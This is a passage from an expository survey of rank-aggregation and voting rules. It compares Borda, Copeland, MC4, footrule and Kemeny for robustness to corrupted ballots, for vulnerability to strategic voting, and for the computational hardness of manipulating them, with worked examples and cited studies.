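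| Rule | Honest voters unanimous | Honest voters with phi = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| Footrule | 50% | 13.8% |
| Copeland, MC4, Kemeny | 50% | 20% |

Under Borda, the top two items are on average 0.53 points apart on the noisy honest ballots, and a hostile ballot can put the second ahead of the first by 6 points. Footrule depends on how often items appear in the top places. The third item in the true order appears in the top three only 16 percentage points more often than the fourth, so hostile voters who list the fourth item there and leave out the third soon close the gap. Copeland and MC4 change their rankings only when the majority preference between some pair of items changes. Honest voters order two neighbouring items correctly 62.5% of the time, and that lead disappears if a fifth of all voters are hostile.

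As the list length m grows, Borda's threshold falls roughly as 1/m, while the thresholds for Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny stay at 20%. Footrule's threshold also stays above a fixed positive level, because the differences in top-place frequencies do not shrink to zero. This is a strong argument against using Borda for long lists that outsiders can tamper with, such as search results.

### A measured comparison of Borda and Copeland

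Le Caillec and colleagues tested the two rules in a network where no central computer collects the ballots. Each agent starts with its own ranking. At every step, two connected agents average their estimates of the Borda points or of the pairwise vote shares. Each agent then derives a ranking from its estimate. Corrupted agents follow the same procedure but start from a false ranking.

They first prove a lower bound on the share of corrupted agents needed to change the result. Under the Mallows model with m items, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m for Copeland and 1/m^1.5 for Borda, which favours Copeland on long lists. However, the bounds are very loose. For seven items and phi = 0.6, they are 1.4% for Copeland and 1.6% for Borda, while the actual thresholds in the table above are 20% and 8.2%.

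The experiment used 3,000 agents, seven items and phi = 0.6. It ran 1,000 trials at each of 25 corruption levels, with between 1% and 45% of the agents holding the exact reverse of the true order. For each size of error, the plotted curve shows the lowest corruption level at which at least one trial exceeded that error. Copeland failed at lower corruption levels than Borda early in the process, but it had the smaller Kendall tau error once the agents had exchanged more information. Both rules tolerated far more corruption than the theoretical bound.

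A calculation for a very large electorate with complete information helps to explain why Copeland starts to make errors earlier than Borda but loses less accuracy. When 20% of the ballots are reversed, all six majorities between neighbours in the true order flip. The five middle items each lose to the item just below but beat the item just above, so their Copeland counts don't change. The top item loses one win and the bottom item gains one, which leaves the top two items tied and the bottom two tied. Borda keeps the whole true order until 34.8% of the ballots are reversed, but by about 37% it returns the complete reverse.

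Borda is more vulnerable to ballots that put the second item on top and the first at the bottom than to reversed rankings, which Le Caillec and colleagues describe as the worst case for an attack. A reversed ballot puts the second item only one point ahead of the first, whereas the other kind puts it six points ahead, so the attackers need 8.2% of the electorate instead of 34.8%. The experiment therefore makes Borda look much more resistant than it would be against an attacker who wanted to demote one particular item.

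### Reporting ties instead of fragile orders

If two items are nearly tied, a few ballots decide their order under any rule that must return a strict ranking. Goibert and colleagues describe an electorate concentrated on two rankings that differ only in one pair of neighbours. Very little corruption can reverse that pair, although the rest of the ranking is hard to change. They compare this to fake reviews, which can lift a product above its closest competitors with little effort.

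Their remedy is a bucket ranking, in which items in the same bucket are tied and the buckets are strictly ordered. The breakdown function then needs a distance between bucket rankings. One of the distances they use takes each strict ranking that the new output allows, finds its distance to the closest strict ranking that the old output allows, and returns the largest of these values. If corruption only breaks a tie, this distance is zero. Corruption counts as damage only when the new output allows an order that the old output ruled out.

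The Downward Merge algorithm starts from a strict ranking, such as Kemeny's, and counts two items as different only if their pairwise vote is further from 50% than a set threshold. It looks for stretches of neighbouring buckets (groups of tied items) in which every pair of items is within the threshold. It merges the stretch whose most lopsided pair is closest to the threshold, and repeats until no such stretch remains.

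Suppose the Kemeny ranking is ABCD, and 52% of voters prefer B to C, 51% prefer C to D and 70% prefer B to D. With a threshold of two percentage points, a merging algorithm may tie B with C or C with D, but not all three, because B and D are too far apart. Merging the closest pair first would tie C and D. Downward Merge ties B and C instead, so varying the threshold can produce bucket rankings that the simpler method never returns. At this threshold, however, it still ranks C strictly above D, and an attacker can reverse that majority by changing just over 1% of the ballots.

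Goibert and colleagues tested the method on distributions over four items, starting from Kemeny's ranking. On distributions concentrated on two neighbouring rankings, and on randomly generated ones, the merged output was much harder to break than Kemeny's ranking, and its average distance to the ballots was only slightly larger. The method did not help when the voters were almost unanimous or almost evenly spread over all the rankings. A threshold of 50 points ties every item, so no attack can change the output, but the output then contains no information. The experiments stop at four items because the breakdown calculation searches over distributions on all m! possible rankings of m items.

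Buckets help when the closely matched items are all close to one another. They help little on the 51 to 49 profile, where x is nearly level with each of nine items that every voter ranks in the same order. Downward Merge can tie x with y1 at the top, but it cannot add y2 to the bucket because all the voters prefer y1 to y2. After two voters switch, it ties x with y9 at the bottom, so the output changes by eight pairs instead of nine.

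### When only the total error has a limit

In *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016) assume that a true order exists, but not that errors are random. They assume only that the average distance from the ballots to the true order is at most t, and allow the most harmful errors possible within that limit. They treat the ballots like copies of a message sent over a noisy channel, which the voting rule has to decode.

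If the ballots are on average within distance t of the true ranking, the rule that minimises the total distance to the ballots always returns a ranking within 2t of the truth, whichever distance between rankings is used. Its output is at least as close to the ballots on average as the truth is, so both are within t of the ballots on average, and by the triangle inequality they are at most 2t apart. This covers the Kemeny rule when Kendall tau distance measures the errors, and footrule-optimal aggregation when footrule distance does. Choosing the ballot with the smallest total distance to the others guarantees a ranking within 3t of the truth.

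For a wide range of values of t, no rule that returns a single fixed ranking can guarantee an error of less than about 2t. If half the voters submit abcd and half submit bacd, the average error is half a pair whichever order is correct, so the ballots give no basis for choosing between them. Adding more voters in the same proportions does not help. This is the main difference from independent random errors, which cancel out as ballots accumulate.

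The arguments behind the approximation factors give similar guarantees for the other rules. If t is the average Kendall tau error, then:

- Kemeny's output is within 2t of the truth;
- footrule's and Borda's outputs are within 4t;
- Copeland's output is within 8t, because the truth can contradict at most 2t majorities, and sorting by wins at most quadruples that number;
- MC4 has no guarantee of this kind.

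Freund and Williamson's profile of 201 voters and 100 items is again the counterexample for MC4. If the true order is 1 to 100, the average ballot contains 58.6 wrong pairs, but MC4 without restarts returns a ranking with at least 781, more than 13 times as many. This ratio grows with the number of items.

These guarantees are consistent with Borda's sensitivity to a small hostile minority. A hostile ballot that puts x1 last contains m − 1 wrong pairs, so when a share 1/m of the voters submit it, the average error is close to one pair. Borda's output is then also wrong by one pair. This mistake is modest relative to the total error in the ballots and looks large only relative to the number of corrupted voters. Counting voters is the more natural measure if every fake ballot is equally hard for an attacker to submit, whatever it contains.

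Procaccia and colleagues also propose a rule that uses the limit t. It finds every ranking whose average distance to the ballots is at most t, then returns the ranking whose largest distance to any of those is smallest. They tested it on people's rankings of four images by number of dots, or of four states of a sliding puzzle by distance from the solution. The rule came closer to the truth than Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and the other rules in the comparison when its limit was set to the actual average error. It still did better when the limit was a moderate overestimate, but not always when it was an underestimate. A user who has past data on the voters' accuracy could therefore do better than the standard rules. Without such data the limit is a guess, and if it is too low, the output can be up to 4t from the truth, compared with 2t for the rule that minimises total distance.

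## Strategic voting

A strategic voter submits a ranking that differs from their true one to get a result they prefer, whereas an attacker who corrupts ballots may not care which items win. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about strategic voting under rules that accept every possible ranking and pick one winner. If at least three items can win, and the rule does not always elect one particular voter's favourite, then on some profile a voter can get a winner they prefer by misreporting.

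With two items, voters cannot manipulate majority rule, because a false ballot can only help the item they like less. Borda, Copeland, footrule and MC4 all meet the theorem's conditions once a program breaks their ties, so voters can manipulate all four. But the theorem does not cover how often this happens, how many voters it takes or how much they gain, and the rules differ on all three.

### One profile under the four rules

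Suppose two voters truly prefer abc, two prefer bac and one prefers cab. Item a is the Condorcet winner, since it beats b by 3 to 2 and c by 4 to 1. The two bac voters want b to win, so they submit bca. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, calls this burying, that is, lowering a rival to defeat it. Compromising means raising an item above its true place to elect it.

| Rule | Honest ballots | After the two bac voters submit bca |
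|---|---|---|
| Borda | abc (7, 6 and 2 points) | bac (6, 5 and 4 points) |
| Copeland and MC4 | abc | all six rankings tie |
| Footrule-optimal | abc and bac tie | abc, bac and bca tie |
| Kemeny | abc | abc and bca tie |

Under Borda, an item loses a point for each place it falls, so a voter who prefers b can lower a's score by moving a down on a false ballot, without changing b's score. Two voters who each move a down one place remove two points, which is enough to overturn a's one-point lead. The effect grows with the length of the list. With ten items, a voter who ranks b first and a second can take eight points from a by moving it to last place. Adding clones of b widens the gap in the same way without any false ballots.

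Under Copeland and MC4, burying an item changes the result only if it reverses a majority. If one of the two bac voters lies, a still beats c by 3 to 2 and still wins. If both lie, c beats a by 3 to 2. Item a still beats b, because the voters who prefer b had already ranked it higher, so the majorities form a cycle and all three items tie. The two voters have replaced a certain win for their second choice, a, with a tie that includes their last choice, c. If the program breaks the tie at random, lying raises their expected value only if they value a at less than the average of b and c.

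Green-Armytage proves that compromising cannot unseat a Condorcet winner under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A voter who prefers b to the winner a already ranks b above a, so raising b further affects only b's contests with other items, and a still beats everything. Voters who want to unseat a Condorcet winner under Copeland, MC4 or Kemeny must therefore bury it to create a majority against it.

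With three items, footrule-optimal aggregation returns the ranking that maximises the number of voters who put its top item first plus the number who put its bottom item last. On the honest ballots, abc and bac both score 2 + 4. The false ballots move two last-place votes from c to a, so abc and bac both drop to 2 + 2, and burying a does not help b pass it. The ranking bca rises to tie with them. On longer lists too, moving a from second place to tenth on a ballot adds eight to its footrule distance from both first and second place, so the comparison between those two places stays the same.

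Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite showed in 1977 which property a rule would need to prevent such manipulation. Truchon describes this property as strong monotonicity. If x wins, it must still win after any change of ballots in which x does not fall below an item it was above. Ordinary monotonicity requires this only when the order of the other items stays fixed. Borda violates strong monotonicity on these five voters. Item b wins when two ballots read bca but loses to a when they change to bac, even though b has not fallen below any item on either ballot.

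### Manipulating a whole ranking

A voter's goal is less obvious when the output is a ranking. A voter with the true ranking abc might prefer bac to cab, or care only about first place. In *Strategy-proofness of social welfare functions* (1992), Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken defined a voter as preferring whichever output is closer to their true ranking in Kendall tau distance.

In the five-voter example, the two bac voters gain under Borda by this definition too, because their lie changes the output from abc, which has one pair wrong for them, to their true ranking. Under Copeland and MC4 with random tie-breaking, the lie hurts them by raising the average number of wrong pairs from 1 to 1.5. Under footrule, it raises the chance that b comes first from 1/2 to 2/3 but also raises the average number of wrong pairs from 0.5 to 0.67, so whether they gain depends on whether they care about the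 winner or the whole list.

Bossert and Storcken proved an impossibility theorem for groups of voters that needed an additional technical condition. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that two mild conditions are enough. Anonymity requires treating voters equally, and unanimity requires ranking x above y whenever all voters prefer x. With five or more items and an even number of voters, every rule that meets both conditions lets some voter bring the output closer to their true ranking by lying. The same holds with four items when the number of voters is a multiple of four.

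Lederer's proof starts with small cases. For two voters and five items there are 14,400 profiles, and a rule must choose one of up to 120 rankings for each. Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula with about 228,000 variables and 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that no rule satisfies all the conditions. Copying voters and adding items at the bottom of every ballot extends the result to larger cases. The proof assistant Isabelle then verified the whole theorem. The theorem needs a restriction on the number of voters, because with four items and three or five voters some rules satisfy all the conditions.

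Borda, Copeland and MC4 all satisfy unanimity. If every voter prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x ranks above y under Copeland and MC4. Footrule needs careful tie-breaking to satisfy unanimity. For the ballots xyab and abxy, one footrule-optimal ranking is ayxb, which puts y above x although both voters prefer x.

In a second theorem, Lederer proves that voters can manipulate every pairwise-majority consistent rule, including Copeland, Kemeny and MC4 with restarts, when there are at least four items and nine voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters. The proof uses a nine-voter profile whose majorities contain a cycle. Each of five single-ballot changes removes the cycle, so the rule must then return the majority order. If no voter could gain by making these changes, the rule would have to return adcb on the original profile. The same reasoning forces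 dcba on a second profile, which differs only in the third voter's ballot. That voter, who truly prefers dbac, would then gain by lying, because dbac disagrees with adcb on three pairs and with dcba on two.

Suppose that the majorities form a clear order, with no cycles, both before and after a voter lies. Any majority that changed now goes against the voter's true preference, so the new order is worse for them. Truchon argues from this that judges need more skill to manipulate Copeland and Kemeny than Borda, because they must exploit a cycle or create one.

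Under MC4, a voter can gain by raising an item they dislike. On the ballots abcde, bcdea and eabcd, MC4 returns abecd, which orders six pairs differently from the second voter's true ranking, bcdea. Item e is third only because it beats a by two votes to one. Suppose the second voter moves a, their last choice, above e and submits bcdae. Then a beats e, the majority preferences no longer form a cycle, and MC4 returns abcde, which differs from the voter's true ranking on only four pairs. The lie also works with the usual restart probability of 0.15. Under Copeland, it gains nothing on average. The four rankings that tie on the honest ballots differ from the voter's true ranking on an average of four pairs, the same number as abcde, which Copeland returns after the lie.

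Footrule's failure of monotonicity also lets voters manipulate it. In the earlier example with three ballots abc, one bac, two cab and two cba, the output is abc, the exact reverse of the last two voters' ranking. If those two submit cab instead, the output becomes cab, which disagrees with their true ranking on only one pair.

One voter can also do this alone. If only one of the two cba voters submits cab, abc and cab tie. That lie is enough if the program breaks the tie towards cab. If it breaks the tie towards abc, the same lie works in a profile where the other voter honestly prefers cab. By the same reasoning, a single bac voter can manipulate Borda, either in the five-voter example or in one with an honest bca voter.

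*Strategy-proof preference aggregation* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2014) uses a narrower definition of manipulation. A lie succeeds only if the new output lies between the old output and the voter's true ranking, meaning that it keeps every pair that those two rankings order alike. The Kemeny rule with a fixed tie-breaking order cannot be manipulated in this sense. Suppose that an honest ballot gives the output r, and a false one gives s, which lies between r and the truth. The honest ballot favours s over r by exactly the distance between them. Since r still won, the other ballots must favour r by at least that distance. No ballot can favour s by more than that distance, so a false ballot can at most make s tie with r. In that case they were already tied under the honest ballot, and the tie-breaking order picks r over s both times.

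Borda, footrule and MC4 all fail even this weaker test, as the examples above show.

A voter who disagrees with the Kemeny ranking on every pair cannot gain by lying, because every ranking lies between that voter's ranking and its reverse. Lederer shows that other voters can gain a great deal. Lederer's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can increase the number of pairs on which the output agrees with a voter's true ranking. For Kemeny with ten items, the ratio is between 35 and 45. For Borda with three or more items, it is infinite, because a voter with no agreement can get some by lying. The footrule's ratio is also infinite for three items, since the cba voter in the example above goes from no agreement to agreement on two of the three pairs. The lowest ratio in Lederer's analysis is m − 2 for m items, achieved by a rule that sorts items by the worst position any voter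 gives them.

### How often manipulation is possible

Most studies of how often voters can manipulate a rule concern changes to the winner. They differ in whether one voter or a large coalition votes dishonestly. Shmuel Nitzan studied single voters in 1985, using random ballots with all rankings equally likely. Donald Saari found in 1990 that, among rules that score positions, Borda minimises or nearly minimises the chance that a small group can manipulate the result.

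A calculation for three items and a large random electorate shows why. First place earns 1 point, second place s and last place 0. One false ballot can shift the gap between the top two items by as much as the larger of s and 1 − s, which is 1 point under plurality (s = 0) and half a point under Borda (s = 1/2). The typical gap is only about 13% smaller under Borda. Relative to the typical gap, the range of results in which one voter matters is therefore about 58% as wide under Borda as under plurality, and no other value of s makes it narrower.

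Other rules resist manipulation by large coalitions better than Borda does. Green-Armytage reports that John Chamberlin compared plurality, Borda, Coombs and Hare in 1985 in elections with four candidates. Hare (instant-runoff voting) repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, while Coombs removes the one with the most last places. Borda was the most manipulable and Hare the least, both with random ballots and when voters preferred candidates whose political positions were close to their own. In *Some Further Results on the Manipulability of Social Choice Rules*, Favardin and Lepelley (2006) also found Borda the most manipulable of six rules in three-candidate elections, assuming that every division of the voters among the possible rankings was equally likely.

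Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, worked out exactly which three-item profiles a voter or a coalition can manipulate under Borda and Copeland, and concluded that Borda is significantly more vulnerable. Merlin and Saari had already characterised manipulation of Copeland in 1997.

Green-Armytage's study has the most detailed numbers. Green-Armytage tested whether voters who prefer another candidate to the one who wins under honest voting could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together. Some of the data came from the American National Election Studies, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100 between 1968 and 2008. Green-Armytage turned the ratings into rankings and treated every set of three to six politicians from a presidential election year as an election, which gave 931 elections with three candidates.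 Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest. The table gives the share of elections that a coalition could manipulate.

| Candidates | Borda | Plurality | Minimax | Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.3% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 88.5% | 62.3% | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 92.1% | 69.6% | 56.8% | 22.1% |

Green-Armytage did not test Copeland, but the minimax column suggests how rules that elect Condorcet winners behave. With three candidates and no ties, minimax elects the same winner as the Kemeny rule, so minimax's 28.0% also applies to Kemeny. Nearly all of minimax's vulnerability came from burying. Compromising alone could change its winner in 0.8% of the three-candidate elections, compared with 20.2% for Borda.

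Simulations with 99 voters and four dimensions of political opinion gave similar results, with 44.9% for Borda and 19.8% for minimax. With 99 voters and random ballots, the figures were 99.0% and 95.1%. In a large random electorate the items almost tie, so a coalition of about half the voters can nearly always change the winner, and this model is little help in judging which rule is safer. A small group has much less power. Lirong Xia showed in 2023 that for many rules the chance that B voters can change the result of a random election with n voters is proportional to B divided by the square root of n.

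Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, uses a model in which each voter adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each rule has a critical value of θ. As the electorate grows, the chance that some coalition can manipulate the result approaches 1 below this value and 0 above it. For plurality with m candidates, the critical value is (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

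Let a and b be the first and second items in the shared ranking. The coalition with the best chance consists of the voters who prefer b to a, and its best ballots put b first and a last. These ballots put b ahead of a by (1 − θ)(m − 1)/2 points per voter in the electorate, while the other voters put a ahead of b by θ + (1 − θ)(m + 1)/6. The coalition therefore wins if θ is below Borda's critical value, (m − 2)/(m + 1).

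Durand calls an item a resistant Condorcet winner if, for any two rivals, more than half the voters rank it above both. A coalition trying to elect a rival b contains none of the voters who rank the item above both b and another rival c, so the item still beats b and c whatever the coalition submits. It therefore remains the Condorcet winner, and Copeland, Kemeny and MC4 with restarts still elect it. A voter who ranks at random puts the item above two given rivals one third of the time, so the condition holds in a large electorate if θ + (1 − θ)/3 exceeds one half, which means θ above 1/4.

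| Items | Plurality: critical θ | Borda: critical θ | Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny: safe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

With ten items, a coalition can overturn the Borda winner even when 70% of voters submit the same ranking and the others vote at random. With three items the last two columns are equal, but the rules give different results below the threshold. When θ, the share of voters who submit the same ranking, is below 0.25, a coalition elects b outright under Borda but only forces a three-way tie under Copeland and MC4, as in the five-voter example. Under Kemeny, the coalition can elect b only when θ is below 1/7, because it must also make c's majority over a larger than a's over b.

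Durand tested the model's predictions on data from Netflix and from FairVote, an organisation that promotes ranked voting in the United States. Rates of manipulation differed greatly between the two datasets, but the model ranked the rules by vulnerability accurately in both.

This model also explains how Borda can do well against small groups and badly against large ones. With three items and both rules scored from 0 to 1 point, a coalition of everyone who prefers b to a can shift the gap between them by (1 − θ)/6 of a point per voter under either rule. But the shared ranking puts a ahead of b by θ under plurality and only θ/2 under Borda, because Borda also gives b credit for second place.

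Borda can be manipulable more often than another rule and still be safer on some profiles. In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski call one rule more manipulable than another only if a single voter can manipulate it on every profile where a voter can manipulate the other. They compared versions of Borda that give points only to the top k places. With three or more voters, no version is more manipulable than another in this sense, because for any two versions, each is safe on some profile where the other is not. Manipulation frequencies therefore describe typical electorates under a given model and do not show which rule is safer on a particular set of ballots.

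None of these frequency studies includes MC4 or footrule-optimal aggregation. But with three items and an odd number of voters, MC4 always gives the same result as Copeland, so the comparison by Favardin and colleagues applies to it too. With more items, the two rules can differ whenever there is a cycle, and there appear to be no estimates of how often voters could exploit the difference.

With three items, the critical θ for footrule is 0.20, between the values for plurality and Borda. Supporters of b do best by submitting bca, and their last-place votes for a must then outweigh both a's first places and c's last places. This is one calculation in one model, and it gives no information about longer lists, where footrule is most useful.

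### Restricting the ballots

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may submit any ranking. In *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi study which restrictions on the permitted rankings make Borda immune to strategic voting. When every item comes first on at least one permitted ballot, Borda is immune under every tie-breaking rule only if the permitted ballots are one ranking and its rotations, such as abc, bca and cab.

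Borda is safe here because a voter restricted to these ballots cannot change the point gap between two items without reversing their order. The only permitted ballot with b above a is bca, which gives b a two-point lead. Every permitted ballot with a above b puts a ahead by one point. A voter who prefers b to the winner a therefore cannot give b a larger lead over a by voting insincerely. The same argument works for longer lists, but the set of permitted ballots is tiny, with only ten rankings for ten items. With a carefully chosen tie-breaking rule, Borda is also safe on some other sets of ballots.

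These are exactly the rankings that produce majority cycles, so the restriction that suits Borda is the worst for Copeland and MC4. Majority rule is better suited to ballots that cannot form a cycle. The best-known example is single-peaked ballots, where the items lie on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter prefers the nearer of any two items on the same side of their favourite.

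Suppose the candidates lie on the line in the order b, a, c, and that three voters have the ranking bac and two have abc. Borda elects b by 8 points to 7, and b is also the Condorcet winner. If the two abc voters instead submit acb, which also fits the line, b falls to 6 points and a wins with 7, although three of the five voters rank b first.

Here, if the number of voters is odd, no coalition can lie to make Copeland, Kemeny or MC4 with restarts choose a winner that all its members prefer to the honest one. Suppose that a is the Condorcet winner and every member of a coalition prefers e to a. The majority that prefers a to e contains no member of the coalition, so a still beats e after the lie. The majority preferences in the new ballots cannot form a cycle, so the new ballots also have a Condorcet winner, which cannot be e.

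This protection requires rejecting ballots that do not fit the line. In the opening example, all five true rankings fit the line b, a, c, but the false ballot bca does not, because it puts the middle item last. An election that accepts any ranking would count this ballot, and the cycle would occur even though the voters share a left-to-right order.

### Replies in Borda's defence

The objection that voters can manipulate Borda is nearly as old as the rule. Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out in 1812 that even honest voters would be tempted to rank their favourite's strongest rivals last, which would help mediocre candidates. Truchon quotes Borda's reply to the objection, "My method should be used only with honest people." Later defenders give stronger replies, based on how much manipulators need to know, what they risk and how much they can gain.

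A manipulator needs to know something about the other ballots. Teplova and Ianovski describe the best false ballot for one voter under any rule that scores positions. The voter first lists the items they prefer to the expected winner, starting with the one that has the most points from the other voters. The remaining items follow in increasing order of points. Constructing this ballot requires each item's point total from the other voters. But Green-Armytage found that a much simpler strategy, ranking the chosen candidate first and the candidate who would win under honest voting last, worked in 92% to 99% of the elections in which any coalition could manipulate Borda. In practice, an opinion poll that identifies the two leading candidates could be enough.

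A single voter can sometimes manipulate an election knowing only who would win if they voted honestly. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) study this case in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*. They count a false ballot as a manipulation only if it can never make the voter worse off and sometimes makes them better off. Under Borda, a cba voter who knows that a is winning can safely submit bca, because a is already their worst result and the extra point for b may let it catch up. A bac voter who submits bca to bury a risks electing c, which also gains a point. Berzi and colleagues find that Borda's vulnerability in this setting depends strongly on the numbers of voters and items.

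The risk is greater if the other side retaliates. After the two bac voters in the opening example submit bca, the two abc voters can respond by burying b and submitting acb. Borda then gives c 6 points, a 5 and b 4, so c wins although four of the five voters truly rank it last. If only one of the abc voters responds, all three items tie on 5 points. Fear of electing c may keep voters honest, but if it doesn't, it is a poor defence of Borda, because c's win is the result Laplace predicted. Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny also elect c when both abc voters respond, because c beats both rivals by 3 to 2. But burying a would not have elected b under these rules, so the bac voters had less reason to try it. With both abc voters responding, footrule returns acb.

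The small-stakes argument is most convincing for large electorates of independent voters. One Borda ballot can shift the gap between two items by at most m − 2 points without reversing their order on that ballot, while the gap itself usually grows with the number of voters. Saari's result applies to this situation, but not to small committees or to voters whom a party can instruct. Figure skating panels had so few judges that one could affect the result, and after the 2002 Olympics the International Skating Union tried counting only a random selection of the judges' marks. Truchon notes that this makes manipulation harder and less likely to succeed, but does not prevent it.

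Aki Lehtinen argued in a 2007 paper, "The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men", that strategic voting can improve Borda's results. In Lehtinen's simulations, voters had unreliable information about one another and maximised their expected benefit. Borda elected the candidate with the highest total benefit more often under these conditions than when everyone voted honestly, because voters with strong preferences were the most willing to misreport them. The argument depends on judging a rule by total benefit, so it does not help someone who uses Borda to recover a true order. For that purpose, false ballots reflect what voters hope to achieve instead of their evidence about the order.

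## The computational difficulty of manipulation

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, voters can manipulate every reasonable rule on some profile. But they still have to find a false ballot that works among the m! possible ones. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed that the difficulty of this search could protect a rule. If the search takes an infeasible amount of computation, the rule may be safe in practice, much as a good cipher is safe although a code-breaker could in principle try every key.

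They turned the idea into a yes-or-no problem. Given the ballots of all the other voters and a favoured item x, can the manipulator submit a ballot that makes x win? In the coalition version, several manipulators choose their ballots together. In the weighted version, each voter's ballot counts as a given number of identical ballots. Researchers usually assume that x wins any tie for first place and that the manipulators know every other ballot. Bartholdi and colleagues defend the second assumption as cautious, since a test of security should give the attacker every advantage.

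### One voter

For many rules a single manipulator can use a simple greedy procedure:

1. Put x first.
2. Put in the next place any remaining item that would not overtake x from there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is complete. If at some point no remaining item fits, x cannot win.

On the ballots abcde, bcdea and eabcd, the Borda points are 9 for b, 7 for a, 6 for c, 5 for e and 3 for d. Suppose a fourth voter wants e to win. Ranking e first brings it to 9 points, so no other item can be allowed more than 9. Ranking b second would bring it to 12, but d would reach only 6 there. The voter can then rank c third and a fourth, which brings each to 8, and put b last, which leaves it at 9. The ballot edcab therefore moves e from fourth place to a tie for first with b.

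The procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists, provided that an item's score depends only on which items are below it on the manipulator's ballot, and that having more items below it never lowers the score. Borda and Copeland meet these conditions. Suppose the procedure gets stuck although some other ballot would elect x. Among the items not yet placed, take the one ranked highest on the successful ballot. All the other unplaced items are below it on that ballot, and they are the only items that would be below it in the next free place. Its score in that place would therefore be no higher than on the successful ballot, where it does not overtake x. The procedure could then have placed it there, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

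Bartholdi and colleagues found a rule that breaks this condition among the tie-breaks used in chess tournaments. Second-order Copeland first counts wins, then breaks ties by electing the item whose beaten opponents have the highest total Copeland score. An item's result therefore depends on how its opponents do against one another, which the order of the items below it can change.

The greedy procedure can fail with only four items. Suppose that among the other voters a beats b and c, d beats a and b, and c beats d, each by at least two votes, while b and c tie. The manipulator wants a to win and can change only the contest between b and c. After a, the procedure can put b second and c third, because each would have only one win. Item d then goes last and ties with a at two wins, but d wins the tie-break by 3 to 2, so the procedure reports that a cannot win. However, a does win if the manipulator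 votes acbd. This ballot makes c beat b, so a, c and d have two wins each and equal tie-break scores, and the remaining tie is resolved in the manipulator's favor.

With many such tied pairs, the manipulator may have to consider every combination of results. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard by encoding a logic puzzle as an election. Each clause in the puzzle lists three entries, which are variables or their negations, and the goal is to set the variables to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true entry. Each variable becomes a tied pair of items that the manipulator's ballot decides. Each clause becomes an item that is level with x on wins and three points behind on the tie-break. It has beaten the three items that stand for its entries, and it catches up with x only if all three win their pairs. The manipulator can prevent this for every clause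 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Tie-breaking also affects how hard plain Copeland is to manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh report in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that when ties are broken at random and a single voter wants the best expected result, manipulation is NP-hard under Copeland but remains polynomial under Borda.

### Coalitions under Borda

Two manipulators face a harder problem than one, because they have to divide the points between their ballots. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's*, proved that the two-manipulator problem is NP-hard under Borda. In the elections they construct, both manipulators must put their preferred item x first, a harmless item second and the strongest rival last. If q other items remain, each manipulator has the points 1 to q left to assign to them.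 Each of these items can gain only a limited number of points before it passes x, and the limits add up to exactly the number of points available. Finding two orders that keep every item within its limit is a number problem already known to be NP-hard.

Betzler and colleagues independently proved the same theorem with only three honest voters. With two honest voters, of weights 1 and w, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if w is at most 1 and is NP-hard if w is larger, according to *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020). If all ballots must be single-peaked, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for two manipulators, while *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists the case of three or more as open.

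Reverse is an approximate method in which the manipulators fill in their ballots one after another, each putting x first and the other items in increasing order of their current points. Zuckerman and colleagues proved that it never needs more than one manipulator beyond the minimum. A coalition with one member more than the minimum can therefore always find successful ballots quickly, so the NP-hardness protects Borda only against coalitions of exactly the minimum size.

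Davies and colleagues give an example where Reverse uses more manipulators than necessary. The honest ballots are cabd and bcad, which give c 5 points, b 4, a 3 and d 0, and the coalition wants d to win. Reverse needs three manipulators, but two are enough if they submit dbac and dacb, which bring all four items to 6 points.

Their two improved methods, Largest Fit and Average Fit, first pool the manipulators' scores, ignoring who gives which. If every item receives one score per manipulator, a program can always rearrange the scores into valid ballots with the same totals. Largest Fit gives the highest remaining score to the item with the fewest points. Average Fit takes the points each item can still receive without overtaking the manipulators' preferred item, divides them by the number of scores the item has yet to receive, and gives the next score to the item with the largest result.

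The tests used elections with 4 to 128 items. In one set, all rankings were equally likely, and in the other, ballots came from an urn model in which voters' rankings tend to be similar. Under this model, the second ballot has about an even chance of copying the first. The table gives the share of elections in which each method used the smallest possible number of manipulators.

| Method | Random ballots (32,502 elections) | Urn model (31,529 elections) |
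|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Largest Fit | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Average Fit | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Reverse's success rate on random ballots fell from 94% with four items to 65% with 128, while Average Fit still succeeded 98% of the time with 128. Largest Fit sometimes used 14 more manipulators than necessary in the urn model.

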